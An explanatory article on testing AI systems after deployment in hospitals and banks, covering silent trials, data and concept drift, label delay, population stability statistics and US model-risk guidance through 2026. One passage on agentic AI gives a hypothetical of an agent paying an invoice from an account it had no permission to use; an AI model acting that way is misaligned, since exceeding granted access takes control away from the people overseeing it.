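# Continuous testing of AI accuracy, correctness and misuse after deployment in regulated organisations

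## What is tested before and after launch, and by whom

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to spot patients who are getting worse. Their regulators want to know whether the systems work. A test before launch shows this only in part, because a system that passed can later deteriorate without any visible fault, and people can misuse it (use it for a harmful, forbidden or unapproved purpose). Monitoring is any measurement of an AI system in real use, whether continuous or at intervals.

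Four parties share the work. The developer builds the system or the AI model inside it, and is the supplier to any organisation that rents the model. The deploying organisation is the bank, hospital or agency that uses the system. An independent auditor examines the system on a schedule against stated criteria. The regulator writes the rules, and in some sectors it must also approve a product before anyone can sell it. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, reports that during 2026 the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use.

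### Why passing once is not enough

Tests before launch use old cases, and later inputs may differ from them, which is called data drift. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a severe example from a children's hospital in Toronto, where a model used kidney ultrasounds of infants to predict which kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90 on images from the original collection but 0.50 on new patients in 2020, when it flagged every kidney as blocked. (The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random other case, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

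The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had more of their blockages on the right side. Adding age and side to the model's inputs raised the AUC to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. A borrower with a given income and debt is more likely to default in a recession than in a boom, so a credit model trained in the boom years will underestimate the risk in a recession even if the mix of applicants hasn't changed. With X for the inputs and Y for the correct answer, data drift is a change in P(X) and concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the inputs. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring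 research, treats concept drift as one form of data drift, while *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) uses "drift" to mean concept drift alone. Because usage varies, anyone buying a tool with a "drift alert" may need to ask which kind it detects.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in workflow and clinicians' behaviour among the things that can alter a medical system's performance after development. It also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

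A supplier may also update the model while its customers are using it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records that practitioners have difficulty keeping up with vendors' rapid releases. Even an unchanged language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a model that is right nine times in ten will usually pass a test that asks the question once. A tester therefore has to repeat the question and measure how often the model answers correctly, whereas an ordinary software test gives a pass or a fail.

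### The life of one system

Testing tends to run through seven stages, though organisations skip or merge some of them.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Development tests | Testers score the system on past cases it did not learn from | Developer |
| Independent validation | People who did not build the system check that it is fit for its stated use | A separate team in the deploying organisation, or an outside firm |
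| Shadow mode | The system runs on live cases beside current practice, and nobody acts on its outputs | Deploying organisation, with the developer |
| Staged release | A few teams or sites start using the system, then more | Deploying organisation |
| Monitoring | Staff and software track inputs, outputs, errors and use | Deploying organisation; the supplier for what only it can see |
| Scheduled review | Reviewers repeat the validation, or an auditor examines the system | Validators or auditor; a regulator may inspect the record |
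| Retraining or withdrawal | The developer changes the model, or the organisation stops using it | Developer and deploying organisation; some regulators can order it |

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes most of this testing for one system, CHARTwatch, which predicts which general medicine patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will die or need intensive care. The hospital built the system itself, so it was both developer and deployer.

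The team developed the model on admissions from April 2011 to December 2019. Shadow mode began in November 2019 and was planned to last four months. During that time the hospital switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, and the team had to rescale the result before it reached the model. Connections to the databases of medications and nurses' notes were unreliable, so the team dropped both sources, with no loss of performance. Then COVID-19 forced the hospital to rearrange the ward and extended shadow mode by six months. Two of the seven medical teams began to receive alerts in August 2020, and the full system was running by 20 October.

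The AUC was 0.76 over the first 19 months of live use, compared with 0.79 in the silent period. The developers had set the alert threshold to reach a precision of 40%, meaning that 40% of flagged cases would be true positives. Precision was 31% in the silent period and 27% in live use.

Those percentages depend on the ground truth, the correct answer an output is scored against. Here a true case was a patient who died or moved to intensive care, the ward's own higher-care unit or palliative care. If only death and intensive care count, precision rose after launch from 17% to 26%, so whether the alerts got better or worse depends on the definition. Acting on the alerts also distorts the figures, because a patient whom an early alert saves from intensive care may be counted as a false alarm.

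The hospital also tracked whether staff responded to alerts with the recommended checks of vital signs. They did so for an average of 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by the winter of 2021–22. A committee of clinicians and data specialists met weekly at first, then monthly. In March 2022, after feedback that a few patients were triggering a great many alerts, the team began silencing each patient's alerts after the fifth.

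Both Toronto hospitals relied heavily on shadow mode. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), large payment processors run candidate models this way as standard practice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS team did the same with software that reads chest X-rays, and used the results to choose settings and prepare the safety documents. Medicine has no agreed way of doing it, though. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a worldwide review of silent trials, which found that teams differ hugely in how they run them and what they measure. Shadow mode also cannot show how staff will react to the outputs, because nobody sees them.

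Retraining a model on newer data can be the wrong response to a fault found in monitoring. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* points out that corrupted data and real concept drift can look alike to a detector that tracks only the error rate. Retraining on corrupted data would build the fault into the model. The troponin and JPEG problems both lay in the data feed, and the remedy was to correct the data before it reached the model. Other options are to alert a person or roll back to an earlier version.

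### Flags, misses and false alarms

Suppose a bank's system screens 10,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent. It flags 80% of the fraudulent payments, a rate called its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is 160 / 650, or about 25%, so about three in four flags are false alarms, even though the system's error rates seemed respectable. Overall accuracy doesn't help here, because this system is right on 94.7% of payments, while a system that never flagged anything would be right on 98%.

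Precision also changes with the amount of fraud, even if the system's error rates stay the same. If fraud halves to 100 cases, the system makes 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, and precision drops to 14%. A monitoring team that tracks only precision could mistake a fall in fraud for a fault in the model.

Sensitivity is harder to track after launch than precision. Investigators learn the precision from reviewing the flagged payments, which they do anyway. But the 40 missed frauds are among 9,350 payments that nobody had a reason to open, and a random check of 500 of those would find about two. Estimates of sensitivity are also less certain when there are few known frauds. With 200 known frauds, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. With 20 known frauds in a month, the margin is about 18 points, which is too wide to reliably detect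 a real fall from 80% to 70%.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports how Google's mammogram-reading system performed in shadow mode at 12 NHS screening sites. Screening found cancer in only 73 of 9,266 women, and the figures varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

Their study also shows that ranking cases well is not enough without good calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among cases with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about one in ten should turn out positive. A system can rank cases well while its scores run too high, and any fixed cut-off will then flag too many. At the NHS sites the system ranked cases well, with an AUC of 0.98, as in older data. But the team had set the cut-off on data from 2016, and in 2023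 the system would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other. Human first readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the cut-off, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. New equipment can have a similar effect. In the older data, the call-back rate was 10.9% for images from a newer scanner and 6.3% for images from an earlier model by the same manufacturer.

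### When the right answer comes late

Kelly and colleagues could spot the excess call-backs in two weeks because counting call-backs requires no ground truth. Finding out how many cancers the system misses takes far longer. British women go for screening every three years, and the researchers followed up for 39 months to catch cancers found between visits or at the next one. The time between an output and when its ground truth becomes available is called the label delay. For payment fraud, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes observation windows of 120 days or more as common.

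A monitoring team therefore works with two clocks, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* puts it. Checks on the inputs can run immediately, and anything that involves accuracy lags by the length of the delay. To fill the gap, teams use substitutes:

- They compare new inputs with the development data, as lenders do with drift statistics for credit models.
- They estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If the average predicted probability among 650 flags is 25%, about a quarter should be true. This works only while the model stays calibrated, and concept drift destroys calibration. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that the estimates then typically come out too high.
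- They score against an earlier event that tends to go with the real outcome. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the example of readmission within 30 days as a stand-in for outcomes at 90 days.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation in which precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that worked without ground truth gave a reliable signal. A detector with access to ground truth caught the fall several steps late when labels were delayed by a week, and never caught it when they were delayed by a month. The month-long delay was a limited test, because the simulation covered only about 33 days and left the detector almost no labelled data. The failure of the other monitors is more worrying, because they may be all an organisation has in the first weeks or months after a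 change.

### What NIST found

Rao and colleagues set out to map these difficulties in their NIST report, which carries the number AI 800-4 and appeared in March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025. One brought together 33 people from federal agencies, another 26 outside experts, and a larger one 157 participants. The staff also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they heard and read into six kinds of monitoring:

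- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended. CHARTwatch's AUC belongs here.
- **Operational:** whether the service stays up. CHARTwatch was online more than 99% of the time in its first year.
- **Human factors:** how people and the system work together, such as how often staff follow up an alert.
- **Security:** whether the system is open to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it keeps to laws, regulations and standards.
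- **Large-scale impacts:** its wider effects on people's lives.

The report's main finding is that the field lacks validated methods and agreed standards. Participants lacked good ground truth and were often unsure what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. Some could not tell which AI tools their own staff were using, because employees used personal accounts. Compliance received a smaller share of the discussion than most other kinds of monitoring in both the workshops and the papers, which is unhelpful for organisations that have to satisfy a regulator.

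This is a collection of practitioners' views and does not measure how many organisations monitor well. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found that 45 of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool offered no formal evaluation of it. Most of those 45 were vendors' websites and similar non-academic material. Another 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in live use. In medicine, El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 studies that met their criteria, only some of which observed a system in live use. An organisation that buys a monitoring tool will usually have to find out for itself whether the tool works.

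The NIST report leaves open the question of who should monitor an AI system after deployment. A supplier knows when it has changed the model but often cannot see how customers use it. The deploying organisation sees outcomes such as a loan default or a missed diagnosis but can see little of how the model works internally. Participants also asked who is responsible for fixing an incident (an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or broke a rule), and how far to trust an organisation's monitoring of its own compliance.

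Organisations also have to decide how often to test. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Naveed and colleagues found scheduled checks more prominent for traditional models and real-time checks for generative AI, where software may have to block a bad answer before anyone reads it. Label delay and the number of true cases limit how often accuracy can usefully be measured, so a daily sensitivity figure for the bank above would be mostly noise. Participants also wondered whether events such as a new model version should trigger a check regardless of the schedule. Existing rules can leave the frequency of testing open. For example, *Statement 38* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to test periodically after deployment and to monitor drift against predefined metrics, but it doesn't specify an interval.

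## Credit models in US banks: regular validation and drift checks

A credit-scoring model, or scorecard, estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default. Lenders built the first ones in the 1940s or earlier, and US regulators had published guidance on checking them by 1997, so banks have had decades to work out how to test them regularly.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually build a scorecard from records of which past borrowers defaulted. Default usually means missing three payments in 12 months. Developers divide borrowers into groups by each attribute, such as income, and give each group a weight, ln(g/b), where g is the group's share of all good payers and b is its share of all defaulters. A group with 30% of the good payers and 15% of the defaulters gets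 ln 2, or about 0.69. Logistic regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, then combines the weights into a score that corresponds to a probability of default.

A hypothetical bank uses such a scorecard for credit cards and sorts applicants into five score bands. Each band held 20% of applicants when the developers built the model. The predicted default rates, from the safest band to the riskiest, are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%, which average 4%. These figures are invented, but du Pisanie and colleagues call rates between 1% and 10% commonplace.

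### What the 2011 guidance asked for

From April 2011 to April 2026, the main US text on checking banks' credit models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. It covered every kind of quantitative model in a bank and divided validation into three parts.

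Validators assess whether a model's design is conceptually sound before launch. They ask whether the people in the development data resemble the bank's own applicants, why the developers chose the model's attributes, and how the model compares with alternatives. They also change the inputs slightly to see how much the output changes. If a small rise in income moved an applicant's predicted default rate from 3% to 9%, the model would be unstable.

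Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the scorecard to make real decisions. Staff check that the incoming data are still accurate and complete, and that nobody has changed the code without approval. (Faults in the data feed disrupted both Toronto hospital models.) Staff also compare the scorecard's output with a benchmark, such as another firm's model or data from a credit bureau, and study overrides, where a loan officer goes against the score. Overrides that are frequent, or that regularly turn out better than the model's answer, suggest that the model is missing something.

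Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what borrowers later did. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period not used to develop the model and can be done only once the full forecast period has passed. A scorecard that predicts default within 12 months therefore needs 12 months of repayment records. Developers also test on data they held back while building the model, but the agencies didn't accept this as a substitute for back-testing.

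The value of these checks depends on who does them. The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can get a model changed. They need incentives, competence and influence. The agencies noticed that staff who use a model are less likely to question an output that works to their advantage. A lending team with sales targets, for instance, has little reason to complain about a scorecard that is too generous. So validators should generally have no stake in the result, and control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. One sign of influence is a record of models the bank changed because of validation.

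Each bank was also to keep an inventory of its models, with their purpose, inputs, restrictions on use, responsible staff, and dates of past and planned validation. The restrictions matter because misusing a scorecard often means applying it to loans it was not built for. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), an earlier bulletin for banks and examiners, gives the example of scoring applicants for $1 million loans with a model built for business loans under $250,000. Examiners had found banks using scorecards on products, customers and regions for which nobody had tested them. They had also found staff without the training to monitor a scorecard, and computer systems that could not track one.

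The custom of yearly review comes from the 2011 text, which was less strict. Banks were to review each model "at least annually" to see whether it was working and whether the existing validation was enough. That review could simply confirm earlier work. The agencies recommended repeating the full validation at "some fixed interval", which they left banks to choose.

### Measuring a change in the applicants

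Much of the routine monitoring covers applicants, because banks have data on them long before any loans default. In 1997 the OCC called these checks front-end reports and expected large lenders to run their reports at least quarterly, if not monthly. A small lender might need 6 to 12 months, or longer, to collect enough loans for a valid analysis.

The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI):

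PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a / e)

Here e is a band's share of applicants in the baseline, a is its share now, and Σ means the sum of the results for all the bands. Suppose the shares in the bank's five bands have changed from 20% each to 12%, 17%, 20%, 23% and 28%.

| Band | Baseline (e) | Current (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.511 | 0.0409 |
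| 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.163 | 0.0049 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.140 | 0.0042 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.336 | 0.0269 |

The products add up to about 0.077. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model. The bank would therefore record its applicants as stable.

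Yet the riskiest band has grown by two-fifths. If the bank approved everyone, and each band defaulted at its predicted rate, the overall default rate would rise from 4.0% to 4.7%, or 73 extra defaults in every 10,000 loans. The PSI also doesn't show whether applicants have shifted towards riskier or safer bands. If the shares had moved the other way, to 28% in the safest band and 12% in the riskiest, the PSI would still be 0.077, but the expected default rate would have fallen to 3.3%.

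Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (*The Population Resemblance Statistic*, 2023) trace the 0.10 and 0.25 thresholds to an example in a 1994 work by Lewis, who named the index. They call the numbers arbitrary because Lewis didn't tie them to a particular size of shift or to the number of cases. The 2011 guidance doesn't mention the index.

The number of cases matters because two random samples from an unchanged population will still differ a little, and smaller samples tend to differ more. If the population hasn't changed and the samples contain n and m cases, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for this kind of chance variation. Its shape depends on the number of bands minus one, here four. Chance alone produces a value above 9.49 only one time in twenty. With 1,000 cases in each sample, that corresponds to a PSI of 9.49 × 0.002, or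 about 0.019. The bank's PSI of 0.077 is four times as large, and the probability of getting one at least that high by chance is well below one in a million.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) tested the approximation in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk*. They repeatedly drew pairs of samples from the same bell curve, so any alarm would be false. With samples of 200 to 1,000 cases and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate for the PSI was 3.9% to 6.4%, which is close enough for practical use.

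A fixed threshold of 0.10 therefore means very different things in portfolios of different sizes. These figures are for five bands and no real change:

| Cases in each sample | PSI that chance exceeds one time in twenty | Chance of a PSI above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | about 29% |
| 200 | 0.095 | about 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | practically none |
| 100,000 | 0.00019 | practically none |

Potgieter and colleagues treat the baseline as known exactly because the development and current populations may overlap or depend on each other, so a formula for two independent samples may not fit. This halves the cut-off for 1,000 cases to about 0.0095. Their simulations show the same weakness in the fixed thresholds. With only 50 borrowers, ten bands and no change in the population, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of trials, and a bank following the rule of thumb might have rebuilt a sound model. They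 also simulated a shifted population with a true PSI of 0.10. The measured PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of trials with 50 borrowers but in only 0.03% with 500. Lewis did not suggest that a shift of 0.10 deserves a new model, so the low rate with 500 borrowers is not necessarily a failure. It is harder to defend a rule under which the same shift usually triggers a rebuild in a small portfolio and almost never in a larger one.

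Replacing the thresholds with a significance test creates the opposite problem in very large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 customers at both development and review, in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard choice, gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the change is statistically significant, though few bankers would care about it. Large banks may rescore millions of customers a month, and with samples that large a test will flag almost any difference.

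The bank needs to decide how large a change it can tolerate, and Potgieter and colleagues base their alternative on that decision. If the bank accepts a shift of up to 5 percentage points in any band, for example, the method tests whether the true shift is larger, using a cut-off that depends on the number of cases and bands. The tolerance also limits the effect on predicted defaults, which gives a risk committee a figure that is easier to discuss than a PSI of 0.10. The five default rates in the example add up to 20%, so if no band moves by more than 5 points, the average predicted default rate can't move by more than 5% of 20%, or 1 percentage point.

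Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a measure based on effect sizes, which does not depend on the number of cases, and suggest treating any value above 0.1 as a change of practical importance. For the bank's five bands the value is 0.11, which counts as an important change, although another rule of thumb classes the same applicants as stable. They also propose adding up the overlap between the old and new shares, which is 89% here.

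None of these measures shows the cause of a change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, applicants gain an enquiry and look riskier, although their ability to repay hasn't changed. Two attributes can also shift in opposite directions and leave the average score unchanged. Banks therefore check each attribute as well as the score, and someone still has to find the cause of any change.

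### Waiting for the defaults

Banks can detect concept drift only from loan outcomes, which take a long time to emerge. In its 1997 bulletin, the OCC wrote that it normally takes up to 18 to 24 months for a borrower's creditworthiness to become clear. The data used to develop a model were already two to three years old at launch. A scorecard that went live in January 2024 would therefore reflect applicants from 2021, and the bank might not know until late 2025 how well it had judged its first customers.

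A model's first yearly review comes too early for a full back-test, because only the very first borrowers have a complete 12-month record by then. In 2011 the agencies told banks to fill this gap with "early warning" metrics that start soon after launch, and to back-test later. For a credit card, one such metric could be the share of new customers who miss a payment in their first three months.

When the outcomes do arrive, they are hard to interpret if the sample is small. Du Pisanie and colleagues use the example of 100 customers with an average predicted default rate of 5%, or five expected defaults. Even if the true rate is exactly 5%, the bank will see anything from two to nine defaults about 93% of the time. The scorecard could therefore easily pass even if the true rate were 8%. With 10,000 customers, the usual range narrows to about 4.6% to 5.4% (457 to 543 defaults), and an error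 of half a percentage point would show. Both ranges assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so the true uncertainty is wider.

Calibration needs its own check, as it did for the NHS mammogram system. In an example the OCC gave in 1997, a score of 200 corresponded to 60 good accounts for every bad one in the development data, but only 30 later. If the odds halve at every score, the ranking stays the same and the AUC may barely change, but the bank has about twice as many bad accounts as it planned for. Developers nonetheless often asserted that a model was valid as long as it continued to rank risk.

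Comparing actual with predicted defaults in each score band helps to find the cause. If every band defaults at its predicted rate but total losses are too high, the scorecard is still accurate and the bank has attracted more risky customers than it expected. The OCC had seen this with mailed credit offers, which people with weak scores accepted far more often than people with strong ones. If every band defaults at about twice its predicted rate, the bank can keep the ranking and correct the probabilities. If the gap between safe and risky bands has shrunk, the scorecard is getting worse at telling borrowers apart, and the bank has to weigh the extra losses against the cost of a new one.

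How quickly a scorecard loses accuracy is less clear. The OCC said in 1997 that most were "reasonably tolerant" of changes in the market, but it gave no figures. It was more worried about small-business scorecards, because banks had built and used them only in prosperous years, and it wanted them retested once the economy weakened.

### The applicants whom the bank turned away

A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, however long it waits. If it declines everyone in its riskiest band, it can't check the 9% prediction for that band. The true rate might be 5%, in which case the bank is turning away people as reliable as those in the band it accepts. Its reports wouldn't show the error, because refused applicants don't appear in the loan book.

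The missing outcomes also distort the measures a bank can calculate. With the example's five bands and default rates, the AUC across all applicants is about 0.70. If the bank had been lending to everyone and then stopped lending to the riskiest band, the AUC among its borrowers would drop to about 0.65, even though the model and the applicants hadn't changed. The drop would occur because the bank had removed the people who were easiest to identify as risky. A monitoring team that didn't know about the new cut-off could report that the model had deteriorated. For this sort of reason, the OCC recommended that banks keep a log of changes in lending strategy, but many did not.

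Lenders use methods called reject inference to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. They can assume that rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with similar scores, but that is the assumption they need to test. They can ask a credit bureau how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, but this leaves out anyone who found no other lender. They can also use overrides, the few loans approved despite a score below the cut-off, but loan officers choose those customers for reasons such as large deposits at the bank, so they are probably safer than others below the cut-off.

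The cleanest way to check whether rejections were correct is to approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off and track whether they repay. In the riskiest band, about nine in every hundred of these loans should default if the scorecard is right. The bank loses money on those defaults, and some borrowers end up with debts they can't repay. The stability index doesn't require loan outcomes, so it can include every applicant, but it can't show whether the bank's rejections were correct.

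### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, issued as SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring as the parts of validation. It also keeps effective challenge, and describes a model inventory as common industry practice. It differs from the 2011 guidance mainly in how much the agencies expect and from whom.

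| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into estimates through statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A *complex* quantitative method; no mention of mathematical theories |
| Review | At least once a year | Frequency varies with the model |
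| Use before validation | Possible where data or other limits make validation unfeasible | Possible also for an urgent business need |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in development or use | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Non-compliance | Banks should make their policies consistent with the guidance | No supervisory criticism |

Banks below the $30 billion threshold aren't strictly exempt, because the guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, gives the earlier threshold as $1 billion, but the 2011 document contains no such figure.

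The narrower definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, such as a rule that declines anyone under 18. The example bank's scorecard should remain covered because it is based on logistic regression, even if a clerk could add up the points by hand. Conventional machine-learning models also remain covered, but generative AI does not.

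Under a footnote to the statement about supervisory criticism, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of models. Some duties to validate also come from regulations, which guidance can't repeal. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for its examiners, mentions capital rules that impose such duties on certain banks. But the agencies withdrew that handbook too, along with the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and its advice on front-end reports, overrides and the log of strategy changes.

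Supporters of the change can point to how banks applied the old guidance. Orrick reports that it led banks to spend heavily on validation cycles and documents, and that industry feedback and the OCC's own comments described it as being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had already reminded those banks that its guidance did not require them to validate every model each year. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, argues that a practice suited to one bank may be ineffective at another. Applying the stability index thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25 to every portfolio, for example, is easy to document but often wrong. A yearly timetable also makes little sense for a model whose outcomes take two years to arrive. Under the new text, a bank can concentrate on the models that could do the most damage.

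Much of the case against the new guidance comes from the reasoning behind the 2011 guidance. The agencies warned then that validation is an important check in good times, when estimates of losses can become too optimistic. A bank looking for savings will also see the least need for validation in those times. Because borrowers often default long after a loan is made, a bank that cut back its checks in 2026 might not see the consequences until 2028, and a supervisor who waits for evidence of unsafe practice could act too late to prevent the bad loans. Early-warning metrics and the analysis of overrides were meant to shorten that wait, but the new guidance discusses neither.

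Smaller banks may also find testing statistically harder, because they have fewer borrowers and chance moves their figures more. Many buy scorecards that suppliers developed on other lenders' customers, so it is more important to check how the scorecards perform on their own customers. The new text defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", while the old one also named poor decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. When a scorecard wrongly rejects a creditworthy applicant, the bank loses only some interest, so a bank that tests in proportion to its own financial risk has little reason to look for that error.

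The agencies cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as their reasons. The guidance came with no figures for what the old regime had cost or how many faulty models it had caught. The effect will probably be small at first in large banks, which already employ validation teams and have their own reasons to avoid bad loans. It is less certain whether a bank without such a team will build one now.

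## Generative AI in US banks: testing outside the model-risk guidance

The April 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, and agentic AI, which carries out a task in several steps and can use tools such as a bank's payment system. It covers a scorecard that ranks loan applicants, but not a generative AI chatbot that answers their questions. The agencies excluded both kinds of AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. Banks have to rely on their general governance and risk-management practices instead.

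In its April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies would soon publish a request for information, a public call for comments that often comes before new guidance. The request would cover model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

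### Why the older routine fits badly

A credit scorecard produces one number for one purpose, and within a year or two the bank can check that number against how each loan performed. A chatbot's answer about overdraft fees has no such outcome to check against. Two differently worded answers can both be correct, and an answer can give the right fee but leave out an exception that applies to the customer. The bank has to write down what a good answer must contain, then have people or another AI model grade a sample.

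The grader makes mistakes too. Suppose an AI grader marks 7% of 10,000 answers as wrong. A comparison with human graders shows that it catches 90% of wrong answers but also marks 5% of good ones as wrong. The true share of wrong answers is then about

(0.07 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2.4%

and roughly 490 of the 700 flagged answers are fine. The estimate is also fragile. If the grader actually marks 6% of good answers as wrong, the true share halves to 1.2%. So the bank needs a fairly large set of answers graded by people before it can rely on the automatic grades, and it has to repeat the comparison when either model changes.

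Validation is tied to a stated use, but one language model may have dozens. Staff might use it to draft emails, summarise loan files and look up the bank's policies. If it makes errors in 1% of 9,000 emails and 10% of 1,000 loan summaries, its overall error rate is 1.9%, which looks tolerable but hides the high error rate on loan summaries. New uses are also easy to miss. A scorecard needs an applicant's details to run, but a language model responds to almost any text, so an employee can put it to an untested use without installing anything. The stability index doesn't help much, because employees' requests have no score bands. A bank could sort the requests by topic and compare each topic's share over time, but this would miss changes within a topic.

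Back-testing assumes that the model will still be in use when the outcomes are known. If a bank uses a supplier's language model, the supplier may have replaced it by then.

An agent's errors can take effect at once because it may complete a transaction itself, whereas a lending rule or a loan officer still comes between a scorecard's error and the loan. Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, it will complete ten steps without an error only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). An agent can also reach the right result in a forbidden way, for example by paying a genuine invoice from an account it had no permission to use. Testers therefore have to check each action as well as the result.

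### What examiners began to ask

Bank examiners started asking about AI without waiting for the request for information. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that they had begun to do so during routine examinations. They asked how banks use, limit and monitor advanced models, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). By October regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

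State bank examiners received written materials for inspecting AI before federal examiners did. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September the umbrella group of state supervisors published questions to ask banks, a list of documents to request and risk tiers for sorting AI uses. Examiners' use of the playbook is optional. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of those banks are far below the $30 billion in assets at which the April guidance becomes most relevant, so the playbook could reach many banks that have little other guidance on testing AI.

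Risk tiers let an examiner spend more time on a tool that moves money than on one that drafts emails. They work only if the bank's list of AI uses is complete, and NIST's workshops suggest it may not be.

### The OCC's framework of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which it called the first guidance for examiners on banks' use of AI. The title is misleading, because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. The OCC took the term from an executive order and uses it for everything that federal law had called artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". According to a footnote, the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out. The OCC also disclosed that it prepared the text with the help of AI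 and that a person reviewed and approved it.

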